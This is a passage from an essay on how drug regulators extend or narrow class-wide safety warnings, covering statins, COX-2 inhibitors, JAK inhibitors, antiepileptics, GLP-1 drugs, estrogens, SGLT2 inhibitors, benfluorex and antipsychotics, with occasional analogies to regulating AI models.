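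Judy Staffa and two colleagues at the FDA compared reports of fatal rhabdomyolysis for the six statins then on the US market. They published the figures in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2002.

| Statin | US prescriptions (millions) | Reported deaths | Deaths per million prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerivastatin | 9.8 | 31 | 3.16 |
| Lovastatin | 99.2 | 19 | 0.19 |
| Simvastatin | 116.1 | 14 | 0.12 |
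| Atorvastatin | 140.4 | 6 | 0.04 |
| Pravastatin | 81.4 | 3 | 0.04 |
| Fluvastatin | 37.4 | 0 | 0 |

At the combined rate of the other five, cerivastatin would have had fewer than one death. Doctors report only some of the deaths they see, and publicity about a drug can bring in more reports, so the true ratio is uncertain. David Graham and colleagues avoided that problem in a 2004 study by looking for hospital admissions among about 250,000 patients in US health plans. Among patients taking only one cholesterol drug, rhabdomyolysis was about 12 times as common with cerivastatin as with atorvastatin, pravastatin or simvastatin.

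Part of the explanation was a drug interaction. Gemfibrozil, another cholesterol medicine, slows the body's removal of cerivastatin and raises its level in the blood several times over. Twelve of the 31 people who died had taken both drugs. The FDA's manual now has reviewers index this kind of attribute separately from the class.

Muscle damage is a class effect of statins, but its rate differs from one statin to another. It was therefore right to put a warning on every statin and withdraw only cerivastatin. Withdrawing them all would have deprived millions of people of drugs that prevent heart attacks. Partial pooling can hide an unusually high rate when a drug has few users, as cerivastatin did in its first months.

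### COX-2 inhibitors: where does the class end?

Older NSAIDs such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. COX-1 helps protect the stomach, so companies developed drugs that block mainly COX-2 in the hope of causing fewer ulcers. But COX-2 also helps the body make a substance that prevents clots, while COX-1 helps make one that promotes them. Blocking mainly COX-2 could therefore raise the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

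For three of these drugs, the concern soon had support from trials of each drug:

- **Rofecoxib.** In a trial on preventing bowel growths, 46 of 1,287 patients on the drug had a heart attack, stroke or other clotting event, compared with 26 of 1,299 on a placebo. Merck withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004.
- **Celecoxib.** In a similar trial, serious heart problems and strokes affected 1.0% of patients on a placebo, 2.3% of those on 400 mg a day and 3.4% of those on 800 mg.
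- **Valdecoxib.** In a trial after heart bypass surgery, 2.0% of patients who took it following an injected form had such an event, compared with 0.5% on a placebo.

Three drugs with the same mechanism each did worse than a placebo, which is good evidence of a class effect. In February 2005 the FDA's advisers agreed that all three raised cardiovascular risk, but they still voted to allow each on the market, by 31 to 1 for celecoxib, 17 to 13 for valdecoxib and 17 to 15 for rofecoxib. Celecoxib stayed on the market, but rofecoxib never returned, and Pfizer withdrew valdecoxib in April at the FDA's request, partly because it also caused severe skin reactions.

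The FDA then required a boxed warning on the older prescription NSAIDs too. *COX-2s and NSAIDs must add warnings, patient guides to package inserts* quotes an agency official calling the heart risk "a class effect". There was less evidence for this wider class because few of the older drugs had been through long trials against a placebo. In 2013 a group at Oxford combined the results of hundreds of NSAID trials. COX-2 inhibitors raised the risk of major heart and blood-vessel events by about 37%, and diclofenac, one of the older drugs, by about 41%. High-dose naproxen, another older drug, did not clearly raise it. The FDA had been right to look beyond the COX-2 inhibitors, though the wider class seems to have included at least one drug with a lower risk.

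The FDA also wanted a trial comparing celecoxib with the older drugs. The PRECISION trial, published in 2016, randomly assigned 24,081 arthritis patients with a raised risk of heart disease to celecoxib, naproxen or ibuprofen. In the celecoxib group, 2.3% of patients had a heart attack or stroke or died from heart or blood-vessel disease, compared with 2.5% in the naproxen group and 2.7% in the ibuprofen group. These results showed that celecoxib was not substantially worse than the older drugs.

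PRECISION undermined the idea that celecoxib, at an ordinary dose, is more dangerous than older painkillers because it belongs to the same narrow class as rofecoxib. But it didn't show that celecoxib is free of risk. Nobody took a placebo, so all three drugs could have raised the risk by similar amounts. Patients on celecoxib took about 209 mg a day on average, roughly half the lower dose in the bowel trial, and more than two-thirds of all patients stopped taking their assigned drug before the end.

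### JAK inhibitors: warnings based on another drug's trial

Janus kinases (JAKs) are four enzymes that pass on signals inside immune cells. Drugs that block them reduce inflammation and treat rheumatoid arthritis and other diseases. In 2012, the FDA approved the first of these drugs for rheumatoid arthritis, Pfizer's tofacitinib, and required a large safety trial.

That trial, ORAL Surveillance, enrolled 4,362 people with rheumatoid arthritis who were at least 50 and had at least one other risk factor for heart disease. It compared two doses of tofacitinib with TNF inhibitors, an older type of arthritis drug, over a median of four years. Among patients on tofacitinib, 3.4% had a heart attack or stroke or died from heart or blood-vessel disease, compared with 2.5% of those on TNF inhibitors. Cancer developed in 4.2% and 2.9%, respectively. The trial was designed to show that tofacitinib was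 not much worse than TNF inhibitors, but it failed to show this for either outcome.

In September 2021 the FDA required new boxed warnings about heart problems, cancer, blood clots and death on tofacitinib and two other JAK inhibitors, baricitinib and upadacitinib. It also restricted all three to patients for whom TNF inhibitors had failed or caused intolerable side effects. The FDA acknowledged that baricitinib and upadacitinib had not been through a comparable trial, but it included them because they share tofacitinib's mechanism and might share its risks. In the earlier formula, this means it judged s, the probability of a shared cause, to be high enough to act on.

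The FDA had a good case for this. Both drugs already had boxed warnings about infections, cancer and clots, so it was adding to existing concerns. Most arthritis patients could also take a TNF inhibitor instead, so a mistake would have done fairly little harm. Some later evidence supports the decision. In a study of medical records from several countries, sponsored by baricitinib's maker, Eli Lilly, patients on baricitinib had about 50% more clots in their veins than similar patients on TNF inhibitors. The EMA reviewed five JAK inhibitors and in late 2022 recommended that people over 65, smokers and others at high risk take them only if they had no suitable alternative.

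Critics reply that the drugs do not block the same enzymes equally. Upadacitinib acts mainly on JAK1, while baricitinib blocks JAK1 and JAK2. ORAL Surveillance also had no placebo group, so part of the difference may be because TNF inhibitors protect the heart. A US study of about 100,000 arthritis patients in ordinary care found almost no difference in heart attacks and strokes between tofacitinib and TNF inhibitors. Among the patients who would have qualified for ORAL Surveillance, the rate was 24% higher with tofacitinib, though that could have been chance. The danger may be mainly to older people who are already at high risk. If so, the warning is least useful for the young patients who take these drugs for eczema or hair loss.

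A 2024 analysis of trials in skin disease found no significant increase in heart problems or clots, but the trials followed patients for only about five months on average, too short to rule out a harm that took years to emerge in the arthritis trial. Leung, Bhutani and colleagues (2025) object more generally in *FDA Boxed Warnings* that many boxed warnings on drugs used in dermatology lack high-quality evidence, and they cite class labeling as one reason.

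I think the FDA's decision was reasonable in 2021, but the shared mechanism doesn't fully explain which JAK inhibitors got the boxed warning. The agency left out ruxolitinib tablets, which block JAK1 and JAK2, because doctors prescribe them for blood disorders rather than for arthritis and similar diseases. Later that month it approved a ruxolitinib cream for eczema with the boxed warning, although much less of the drug reaches the blood through the skin. In 2022 it approved deucravacitinib, a psoriasis pill that blocks TYK2, the fourth member of the JAK family, without a boxed warning. The label includes only a statement that it is not known whether blocking TYK2 carries the risks of other JAK inhibitors.

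## Drug warnings that were extended too far

The FDA extended tofacitinib's boxed warning to baricitinib and upadacitinib although nobody had run a comparable trial of either drug. Regulators have done the same in other drug classes, sometimes on weaker grounds, and later evidence has made some of those warnings look too broad. Four examples, each based on a different kind of similarity, are the warnings on antiepileptic drugs, weight-loss drugs, menopausal estrogens and a group of diabetes drugs.

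### Antiepileptic drugs: one result for eleven drugs

Antiepileptic drugs prevent seizures, and doctors also prescribe them for bipolar disorder, migraine and nerve pain. In 2005 the FDA began asking the drugs' makers for trial data on suicidal thoughts and behavior. Mark Levenson, an FDA statistician, combined 199 placebo-controlled trials of 11 drugs in *Statistical Review and Evaluation Antiepileptic Drugs and Suicidality* (2008). He estimated that 0.43% of patients on a drug had suicidal thoughts or behavior, compared with 0.24% of those on a placebo. Four patients killed themselves, all of them on the drugs.

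The table gives the results overall and for six of the drugs. For events this rare, an odds ratio of 2 means the event was about twice as common on the drug.

| Drug | Patients with an event, on the drug | Patients with an event, on placebo | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topiramate | 40 of 7,742 | 8 of 3,971 | 2.53 (1.21 to 5.85) |
| Lamotrigine | 27 of 2,865 | 11 of 2,070 | 2.08 (1.03 to 4.40) |
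| Pregabalin | 7 of 7,201 | 2 of 3,125 | 1.88 (0.41 to 13.58) |
| Gabapentin | 2 of 2,903 | 1 of 2,029 | 1.57 (0.12 to 47.66) |
| Divalproex | 11 of 1,327 | 9 of 992 | 0.72 (0.29 to 1.84) |
| Carbamazepine | 2 of 252 | 3 of 250 | 0.65 (0.08 to 4.42) |
| All 11 drugs | 104 of 27,863 | 38 of 16,029 | 1.80 (1.24 to 2.66) |

Only topiramate and lamotrigine showed a clear increase on their own, and they accounted for 67 of the 104 events among patients on the drugs. Among the other nine drugs, 0.21% of patients on a drug had an event, against 0.19% on a placebo. This comparison is crude because it ignores differences between trials, and because setting aside the two worst results after seeing them makes the rest look better. But it shows how little the data could reveal about most of the class. Levenson also tested whether the odds ratio varied between trials and found no sign that it did, but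 he warned that the test could detect little with so few events. The FDA was therefore assuming that the risk varied little between the drugs, and it had no good way to measure that variation.

The 11 drugs act on the brain in different ways, but their results were generally consistent. In *Suicidal Behavior and Ideation and Antiepileptic Drugs* (2008), the FDA took this as a sign that the risk applies to every antiepileptic drug, whatever the patient takes it for. If drugs with different mechanisms do cause the same harm, a new drug with yet another mechanism may well cause it too. But the consistency is weak evidence, because most of the results were so imprecise that they would look consistent even if the drugs' risks differed a good deal.

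The FDA's outside advisers met in July 2008. Psychiatric News reported that 20 of the 21 accepted the overall finding and 18 wanted to apply it to all 11 drugs analyzed, although Pfizer argued that pregabalin and gabapentin should be exempt. The advisers then voted 15 to 5 to extend the finding to antiepileptic drugs that had not been analyzed. One reason was a fear that doctors would otherwise switch patients to older drugs, which would have no warning but might be no safer. The concern was reasonable, but it wasn't evidence about the older drugs. The advisers also voted 14 to 4 against a boxed warning. In December the FDA ordered an ordinary warning and a patient leaflet for the whole class.

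Drugs approved since then have carried the same warning. *Suicidality Risk of Newer Antiseizure Medications* (Klein, Devinsky, French and colleagues, 2021) looked at ten of them and found five with trials that had checked for suicidality while they were running. In 17 trials with 5,996 patients, 0.30% of those on a drug had suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.35% on a placebo. Three patients on the drugs attempted suicide and none on a placebo did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The older trials had mostly relied on patients to bring up such thoughts themselves, which *Suicidality in Patients With Epilepsy* criticizes.

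Klein and colleagues concluded that there is no current evidence to justify the warning on these five drugs. Their conclusion is fair, but they didn't show that the drugs are harmless. Their confidence interval for suicidal thoughts ran from 0.35 to 1.60 times the risk on placebo, which excludes the FDA's overall figure of 1.80 but not the 1.45 that Levenson found for suicidal thoughts alone. All the patients also had epilepsy that was hard to treat, so the result may not hold for people with bipolar disorder. *Pathophysiology to Risk Factor and Therapeutics to Treatment Strategies on Epilepsy*, a later review from 2024, still lists the warning for all five drugs and many others, more than 15 years after the FDA's order.

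### Weight-loss drugs: a warning inherited from older medicines

GLP-1 drugs mimic a gut hormone that lowers blood sugar and reduces appetite. The FDA has approved three of them for weight loss under the brand names Saxenda, Wegovy and Zepbound. All three had a warning about suicidal thoughts and behavior from the day they were approved, starting with Saxenda in December 2014.

The warning came from reports about various older medicines used or studied for weight loss (FDA, 2026), not from any finding about GLP-1 drugs. The best known is rimonabant, which blocks a receptor that cannabis acts on. It caused depression in some patients, and European regulators suspended it in 2008. Another older weight-loss medicine contains topiramate, which had already received the antiepileptic warning. So the FDA had grouped the GLP-1 drugs with medicines that were used for the same purpose but acted on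 the body quite differently.

For all three drugs, only the weight-loss version carried the warning. Wegovy and Ozempic both contain semaglutide, for example, but the label of Ozempic, the diabetes version, had no such warning. This could have been justified, because the weight-loss doses are mostly higher and people who seek treatment for obesity may be more prone to depression. But the FDA had no data showing that either difference affected the risk of suicide.

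The FDA began investigating in July 2023 after reports of suicidal thoughts in patients on GLP-1 drugs. Its first review, published in January 2024, found no link, but individual trials had too few cases to give a precise answer. The FDA then combined 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients and again found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behavior, or in depression, anxiety or psychosis. It also compared insurance records for about 1.2 million diabetes patients starting a GLP-1 drug with those of about 1.1 million starting another kind of diabetes drug. Intentional self-harm was no more common in the GLP-1 group. In January 2026 the FDA asked the makers of all three weight-loss products to remove the warning about suicidal thoughts, 11 years after it first appeared.

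The insurance study covered people with diabetes, so it is weaker evidence about people who take the drugs only to lose weight. Makers of weight-loss drugs have also tended to exclude people with recent severe depression from their trials. A small risk to that group is still possible, but there was never much reason to single out the weight-loss versions for a warning. The AI equivalent would be putting a warning on model D because some older office agents, built differently, had once deleted files.

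### Menopausal estrogens: the same ingredient at a much lower dose

The Women's Health Initiative was a US research program on the health of women after menopause. In one of its trials, 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 took either a placebo or a daily pill containing estrogens and a second hormone, a progestin. The researchers stopped the trial in July 2002. Each year, the hormone group had about seven more cases of heart disease, eight more strokes, eight more clots in the lungs and eight more invasive breast cancers per 10,000 women than the placebo group. A related study found that dementia was about twice as common among women aged 65 or over who took the hormones as among those who didn't.

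In January 2003 the FDA required a boxed warning on all estrogen products for menopause. The trial had tested one pill at one dose. The new label stated that, for other doses and forms, "these risks should be assumed to be similar" until comparable data were available.

This assumption was weakest for low-dose vaginal products, which women use for dryness and pain. One common tablet contains 10 micrograms of estrogen, less than a fiftieth of the amount by weight in the trial's daily pill. The tablet acts mainly in the vagina, and the level of estrogen in the blood usually stays within the normal range for women after menopause. More of the drug would have to reach the heart or brain to harm them. Blood tests could have shown this difference in exposure without a long trial.

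In 2014 JoAnn Manson, a leading investigator in the Women's Health Initiative, and several colleagues argued in the journal *Menopause* that the FDA should change the label for vaginal estrogen. Carolyn Crandall and colleagues later used the Initiative's records to compare women who used vaginal estrogen with women who didn't. In their 2018 paper, users who still had a uterus had no higher rates of heart disease, stroke, clots or breast cancer than non-users. The women chose whether to use it, so users may have been healthier to begin with. Still, the result matched what the blood tests had suggested.

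In November 2025, almost 23 years after the original warning, the FDA asked companies to remove the boxed warnings about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from estrogen pills and patches as well as vaginal products. It kept the boxed warning about cancer of the womb lining on pills and patches that contain estrogen alone. The FDA argued that the change should cover pills because women in the trial were 63 on average, whereas most women start treatment around menopause, when heart attacks and strokes are much rarer.

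Most critics accepted the change for vaginal products but thought the rest of it went too far. They pointed out that the FDA had relied on a July 2025 panel made up largely of doctors who favored hormone treatment, instead of a regular advisory committee. They also argued that some officials had overstated the benefits for the heart and brain. The trial evidence supports some of their concern. After about 20 years of follow-up, women who had taken estrogen with a progestin still had about 28% more breast cancer than the placebo group. In a separate trial, women who had taken estrogen alone had about 22% less than the placebo group. The 2003 warning treated these products alike, and so did the 2025 decision, which removed breast cancer from the boxed warning for both.

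A similar caution applies to AI products such as Fable and Mythos, which share weights but not safeguards.

### Canagliflozin: two regulators, two classes

SGLT2 inhibitors treat diabetes by making the kidneys pass sugar into the urine. In March 2016 the maker of one of them, canagliflozin, told the EMA that patients in a trial called CANVAS were losing toes and feet about twice as often on the drug as on a placebo. The FDA (2017) reported that the final results confirmed this, with 5.9 amputations per 1,000 patients a year on canagliflozin and 2.8 on a placebo. In a sister trial, the rates were 7.5 and 4.2.

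The mechanism of harm determined whether the two other drugs then on the European market, dapagliflozin and empagliflozin, had the same risk. *SGLT2 inhibitors and lower limb amputation* (2017), the EMA's assessment, considered two possible mechanisms. Canagliflozin's maker thought that passing more sugar made patients lose fluid, which reduced the blood supply to their feet. All three drugs would do that. Dapagliflozin's maker suggested that the harm came from blocking a related protein, SGLT1. If so, canagliflozin would be the most dangerous of the three, because it is only about 158 times as selective for SGLT2 as for SGLT1, compared with about 1,200 times for dapagliflozin and 5,000 for empagliflozin.

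The EMA could not tell which explanation was right and concluded that a class effect could "neither be proven nor disproven". A large trial of empagliflozin had shown no excess of amputations, but its investigators had not recorded them systematically. In February 2017 the EMA recommended a warning on all three drugs. It classed amputation as an identified risk of canagliflozin and only a potential risk of the others. It also told the companies to record amputations, and the foot problems that lead to them, in every trial longer than 12 weeks. Three months later the FDA put its strongest warning on canagliflozin and none on the other two.

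Better evidence arrived quickly because large trials were already running. In a trial of dapagliflozin with 17,160 patients, published in late 2018, 1.4% of patients on the drug had an amputation, compared with 1.3% on a placebo. The confidence interval ran from 16% fewer amputations to 40% more, which rules out a doubling but not a small increase. In 2019 a trial of canagliflozin in patients with kidney disease, in which investigators watched patients' feet closely, found only about 11% more amputations than on a placebo, a difference that could have been chance.

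The FDA (2020) removed canagliflozin's boxed warning in August 2020, a little over three years after imposing it, but kept an ordinary warning on the label. It judged that the risk was real but lower than it had thought. The decision was only partly a correction, because the FDA also gave weight to newly proven benefits for the heart and kidneys.

The FDA has since moved closer to the EMA's class-wide approach. In September 2023 empagliflozin's US label, *JARDIANCE (empagliflozin tablets), for oral use*, had no amputation warning. By February 2026 Cardinal Health's version of the label had one. It reports only 5% more amputations across four large trials, with a confidence interval from 19% fewer to 36% more. But in the trial of patients with kidney disease, there were 4.3 amputations per 1,000 patients a year on the drug and 2.9 on a placebo.

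It is therefore hard to call the EMA's warning wrong. The EMA applied a mild warning to a wide class of drugs and demanded more data, while the FDA applied its strongest warning to a narrow class. Neither regulator has shown that dapagliflozin or empagliflozin causes amputations, but both now have some reason to advise patients to look after their feet.

### What a needless warning costs

A warning is supposed to inform people without denying them a treatment, but it can frighten them away from it. Michael Sperling, one of Klein's co-authors, told The Hospitalist that some patients avoid antiepileptic drugs because of the suicide warning, though nobody knows how many. In the Thomas Jefferson University release *Suicide-Risk Warning on Anti-Seizure Medications Lacks Evidence*, he argued that uncontrolled seizures are more dangerous than the suicide risk in the warning.

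Researchers have studied this cost most closely for antidepressants. In 2004 the FDA combined 24 trials with about 4,400 children and adolescents. Suicidal thoughts or behavior occurred in about 4% of those on an antidepressant and 2% of those on a placebo, and nobody died by suicide. That October the FDA told the makers of all antidepressants to add a boxed warning about young patients, and in 2007 it extended the warning to adults under 25. The finding came from randomized trials and may well be right. Researchers later studied what happened when doctors and parents heard about it.

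Robert Gibbons and colleagues reported in 2007 that young people's prescriptions for the main type of antidepressant had fallen by about 22% in both the US and the Netherlands. They linked this to a rise in youth suicide, including a 14% rise in the US between 2003 and 2004. Critics replied that US prescriptions for children had barely changed in 2004, and that the suicide rate went down in 2005, when prescriptions did fall.

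In 2014, Christine Lu and colleagues published a larger study, using the records of 11 health plans that covered about 7.5 million people. In the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use was 31% below its earlier trend among adolescents and 24% below it among young adults. It was about 15% below trend among older adults, although the boxed warning was not about them. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs were 22% above trend among adolescents and 34% above it among young adults. Deaths by suicide did not change noticeably in any group.

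Lu and colleagues used the poisonings as a stand-in for suicide attempts. Catherine Barber and two colleagues at Harvard objected that this was a poor measure, because most people who overdose take something else, such as a painkiller. Barber's group pointed to other national data that showed no rise in attempts.

In a later study, Lu, Stephen Soumerai and others estimated nearly 6,000 additional suicides among Americans aged 10 to 24 between 2005 and 2010. Youth suicide had been falling before the warnings, and they assumed it would have kept falling. Other things happened in those years too, including a deep recession. The warnings applied to the whole country at once, so there was no similar group without them for comparison.

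Soumerai and colleagues (2024) reviewed this research in *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*. They found 34 studies, 11 of which met their design standards, and concluded that the warnings may now do more harm than good. Soumerai had co-authored some of the studies they reviewed. They also found very little evidence on the intended benefit. Only one study had looked at whether doctors monitored patients more closely for suicidal thoughts after the warnings, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

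The evidence that young people received less treatment is fairly strong, and the fall in treatment among older adults suggests that the effect spread beyond the patients the warning covered. The evidence that more young people died is much weaker. Even so, a regulator can't assume that an unnecessary warning is harmless. The harm also depends on what people do instead. A retailer that gives up a sound AI model can switch to another the same week, whereas many of these patients seem to have gone without treatment.

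### Why the corrections took so long

| Warning | Similarity the regulator used | Time until correction |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidality, newer antiepileptic drugs | Treat the same illness | Still in place in 2024, after more than 15 years |
| Suicidality, GLP-1 weight-loss drugs | Used for the same purpose | 11 years |
| Heart disease, cancer and dementia, vaginal estrogen | Same type of hormone | Almost 23 years |
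| Amputations, SGLT2 inhibitors | Same mechanism | US boxed warning on canagliflozin lifted after 3 years; wider warnings remain |

In all four cases, the regulator extended a warning to drugs for which it had little or no direct evidence of harm. It then needed far more evidence to remove a warning than to add one. The FDA put the suicide warning on GLP-1 drugs without any trial showing that they caused the harm, and removed it after a combined analysis of 91 trials. This is partly unavoidable, because showing that a rare harm is absent takes a very large number of patients. But nobody was required to collect that evidence for vaginal estrogen or the newer antiepileptic drugs, and no date was set for the warnings to lapse without it. The EMA did require data on SGLT2 inhibitors, and an AI regulator could similarly require data whenever it extends a measure to an untested model.

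The regulator could have avoided some of these mistakes more easily than others. For vaginal estrogen, it could have measured how much of the hormone reached the blood. For GLP-1 drugs, it could have looked at patients who were already taking the same ingredients for diabetes. It had no such easy check for the antiepileptic drugs, whose effect on suicidality has no known mechanism, or for the SGLT2 inhibitors, for which two mechanisms were plausible.

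These examples were chosen because the warnings later looked too broad, so they don't show how often class warnings are wrong in general. Estimating that would require following every class warning from a given period, including those that later trials confirmed.

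## Drug harms missed because the class was drawn wrongly

A class can also be too narrow, or be based on a property that has little to do with the harm. People then keep taking a drug that shares the danger because it falls outside the class. This happened in France with the diabetes drug benfluorex, and in the US with older antipsychotics. No ordinary class would have covered all the drugs that shared the harm of the antihistamine terfenadine, because they treated very different illnesses. Regulators eventually began testing each new drug for that harm directly.

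### Benfluorex: an appetite suppressant sold for diabetes

The French company Servier began selling fenfluramine, an appetite suppressant, in 1963. In 1976 it launched benfluorex, under the brand name Mediator, for people with high blood fats and for overweight people with diabetes. After the Mediator scandal broke, the French government asked its health and social affairs inspectorate, IGAS, to investigate. The resulting report, *Enquête sur le MEDIATOR®* (Bensadon, Marie and Morelle, 2011), found that the body converts both drugs into norfenfluramine, a close relative of amphetamine that strongly suppresses appetite.

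Servier's chemists had derived both fenfluramine and benfluorex from norfenfluramine, and the body turns both drugs back into it. Benfluorex breaks down so quickly that it is undetectable in the blood. At the recommended doses, patients taking benfluorex (Mediator) for diabetes had about the same blood level of norfenfluramine, the active substance, as patients taking fenfluramine to lose weight. The level was roughly 50 nanograms per millilitre with either 450 mg of benfluorex or 60 mg of fenfluramine a day.

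Servier did not present benfluorex as an appetite suppressant, although its researchers had described it as a potent one in a 1970 article. In another article in the same volume, they described it as a possible treatment for disorders of fat and sugar metabolism. The World Health Organization gave it a name ending in "-orex", which marks appetite suppressants. Servier tried to get the name changed and failed.

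The first chance to catch the problem came in 1995. Doctors suspected fenfluramine and its close relative dexfenfluramine of causing pulmonary arterial hypertension, a rare and fatal rise in pressure in the arteries of the lungs. In March an international study found that appetite suppressants raised the risk. In May the French drug safety commission decided to restrict all of them, but the drug agency applied the decision only to drugs approved as appetite suppressants. Benfluorex was approved for other uses, so the restrictions did not cover it.

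That same year the health ministry banned pharmacists from putting any of 42 appetite suppressants into medicines they mixed themselves. The list included benfluorex, so pharmacists could no longer use it as an ingredient. They could still sell Mediator, which contained benfluorex, because the drug agency didn't think it was an appetite suppressant. According to Bensadon and colleagues, nobody in the agency's evaluation department noticed.

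More evidence against fenfluramine emerged in 1997, when US doctors described 24 women whose heart valves leaked after they had taken it with another diet drug. The review *Fenfluramine* reports that more than 100 further cases soon followed, in which 27 patients needed new valves and three died despite surgery. That September, both fenfluramines left the US market and France suspended them. *Valvular regurgitation and surgery associated with fenfluramine use* (Dahl, Allen and colleagues, 2008) found leaking valves in 19.6% of the women and 11.8% of the men among 5,743 users at one US clinic. Some of them would have had leaks anyway, but longer use was associated with more leakage, as expected if the drug was responsible.

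French officials opened an informal inquiry into benfluorex in May 1995 because its structure resembled fenfluramine's. Over the next ten years, a technical committee discussed the drug at 17 meetings but never got its similarity to fenfluramine onto the national commission's agenda. In February 1999 a doctor in Marseille reported a patient with a damaged aortic valve, and in June the agency learned of a patient with pulmonary hypertension. Agency staff reclassified the valve case as doubtful without asking for the full records that the doctor had sent. Servier, meanwhile, edited a document for the agency to remove a sentence acknowledging that benfluorex was only a precursor of other substances.

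Bensadon and colleagues concluded that France should have withdrawn Mediator in 1999. The two cases matched the known harms of a drug with the same active product, at the same level in the blood, which made them stronger evidence than two cases would be for an unfamiliar drug. In the formula for a shared cause, s was close to 1. Withdrawing Mediator by mistake would also have done patients little harm, because its benefit was small. The agency had decided in 1987 and again in 1995 that the evidence did not support using it for diabetes, but never enforced either decision.

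Spain's drug agency reported another case of heart valve disease in 2003, and Servier then gave up its approvals for benfluorex in Spain and Italy. According to *Drug-Induced- or Rheumatic- Valvular Heart Disease in Patients Exposed to Benfluorex?*, by 2006 the drug was on sale in the EU only in France, Portugal and Cyprus. About 300,000 people a year were still taking it in France.

Much of the evidence that ended benfluorex's sale came from outside the agency. Irène Frachon, a lung specialist in Brest, and her colleagues studied patients with leaking mitral valves. In *Benfluorex and Unexplained Valvular Heart Disease*, 19 of the 27 patients with unexplained leaks had taken benfluorex, compared with 3 of the 54 whose leaks had a known cause. In Servier's own trial, 82 patients on benfluorex developed new or worse valve leaks, compared with 33 on another diabetes drug (odds ratio 2.97; *Echocardiographic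 Evidence for Valvular Toxicity of Benfluorex*). Most of these leaks were slight and none caused symptoms, so a doctor could easily have missed them without a heart scan.

France suspended Mediator on 30 November 2009, 12 years after it suspended the fenfluramines. IGAS (2011) cited estimates of 500 to 2,000 deaths. In 2021 a Paris court convicted Servier of aggravated deception and manslaughter.

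Servier's conduct explains much of the delay, but the agency made the deception easier by classifying drugs by their approved use, which is proposed by the manufacturer. If the agency had instead grouped drugs that the body turns into norfenfluramine, the class would have had only three members on the French market, including Mediator, and Servier could not have changed that by rewriting the label. An AI developer can similarly relabel a model by selling the same weights under a new name for a new purpose.

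### The same receptor in Parkinson's disease

A class based on norfenfluramine would still have missed some drugs that damage heart valves. Heart valves carry a protein called the 5-HT2B receptor, which responds to serotonin. In 2000 Richard Rothman, Bryan Roth and colleagues found that norfenfluramine strongly activates this receptor. Activation makes cells in the valve multiply, so the valve thickens and no longer closes fully. Other drugs known to damage valves, including an old migraine treatment, also activated the receptor or broke down into something that did. Rothman's group recommended screening every drug that acts on the serotonin system, along with its breakdown products.

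Such screening could catch pergolide, which treats Parkinson's disease by imitating dopamine. Neither its use nor its chemistry would have put it in a class with a diet pill. Doctors began reporting damaged heart valves in patients on pergolide in 2002. In 2007 an Italian team led by Renzo Zanettini published heart scans of patients with Parkinson's disease. Moderate or severe valve leaks affected 23% of those on pergolide and 29% of those on cabergoline, a related drug, compared with 6% of people without the disease. None of the 42 patients on newer dopamine-like drugs, which barely act on the receptor, had such a leak. Pergolide's makers withdrew it from the US market that year.

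A warning on all dopamine-like drugs would have frightened patients away from the safer ones, and a warning on appetite suppressants would not have covered pergolide. Grouping the drugs by their action on the receptor separated the dangerous ones from the others much better than either class did.

### Antipsychotics: a warning on the newer drugs only

Antipsychotics treat schizophrenia, but doctors also give them to people with dementia who are agitated or aggressive. The older "conventional" drugs act mainly by blocking dopamine receptors. The newer "atypical" ones also block those receptors, but they act on others as well and cause fewer movement disorders.

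In April 2005 the FDA's *Deaths with Antipsychotics in Elderly Patients with Behavioral Disturbances* reported on 17 placebo-controlled trials of four atypical drugs in 5,106 patients with dementia. Patients on the drugs were 1.6 to 1.7 times as likely to die as those on a placebo, mostly from heart problems or infections such as pneumonia. The review *Integrated approaches to geriatric mental disorders* gives the death rates as 4.5% on the drugs and 2.6% on a placebo, which is about one extra death for every 53 patients treated.

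Because the four drugs came from three chemical classes, the FDA reasoned that the cause was probably an effect shared by all atypical antipsychotics. It asked for a boxed warning on all of them, including two that nobody had systematically studied in dementia. For the older antipsychotics, it announced only that it was considering a similar warning, although the limited data available already suggested a similar risk.

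This was an odd place to stop, because the FDA did not know which shared effect was killing patients, and the older drugs also blocked dopamine, an obvious candidate. The line between the two groups mainly reflects how often they cause movement disorders, which has no clear connection with deaths from pneumonia or heart failure.

In 2005 European regulators also held off warning about deaths with older antipsychotics, because there was too little data on them. That same year they treated missing data as a reason to warn about strokes. Trials had shown a risk of stroke with two atypical drugs in 2004, and the regulators put a stroke warning on every antipsychotic, old and new, because they could not exclude the risk for the others. The European Medicines Agency's *CHMP Assessment Report on Conventional Antipsychotics* (2008) recounts both decisions.

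Waiting risked leading doctors to switch patients to older drugs that had no warning, a danger the FDA's advisers later saw with antiepileptic drugs too. In December 2005, eight months after the FDA's advisory, Philip Wang and colleagues published evidence that the older antipsychotics might be no safer. Among 22,890 older Americans, those who started a conventional drug were 37% more likely to die within 180 days than those who started an atypical one.

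Two Canadian studies followed in 2007, one led by Sudeep Gill and the other by Sebastian Schneeweiss. The table lists them with the original trials and a later study, *Initiation of antipsychotics after moving to residential aged care facilities and mortality*.

| Evidence | Comparison | Relative risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| 17 randomized trials, dementia | Newer drugs vs placebo | 1.6 to 1.7 |
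| Gill, dementia, living at home, 30 days | Newer drugs vs none | 1.31 |
| Gill, dementia, in long-term care, 30 days | Newer drugs vs none | 1.55 |
| Gill, dementia, living at home, 30 days | Older drugs vs newer | 1.55 |
| Gill, dementia, in long-term care, 30 days | Older drugs vs newer | 1.26 |
| Schneeweiss, all patients over 65, 180 days | Older drugs vs newer | 1.47 before adjustment |
| Residential care, dementia | Older drugs vs none | 1.14 |
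| Residential care, dementia | Newer drugs vs none | 1.17 |

Only the first row comes from randomized trials. In the other studies, doctors chose the drug and may have given older drugs to sicker patients. In the Schneeweiss study, the gap in deaths between older and newer drugs was widest for cancer and heart disease, according to the FDA's *Information for Healthcare Professionals* (2008). An antipsychotic is very unlikely to cause a fatal cancer within 180 days, so some of those patients were probably already dying when they were prescribed the drug. The residential-care study found a clear difference between older and newer drugs only among people without dementia.

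These studies make it hard to believe that the older drugs are safe, although they don't establish that they are worse than the newer ones. In June 2008 the FDA used a power Congress had given it the year before to require the boxed warning on all 11 older drugs. That November the EMA's scientific committee also concluded that the older drugs were associated with more deaths, and that it could not tell whether the risk differed between individual antipsychotics.

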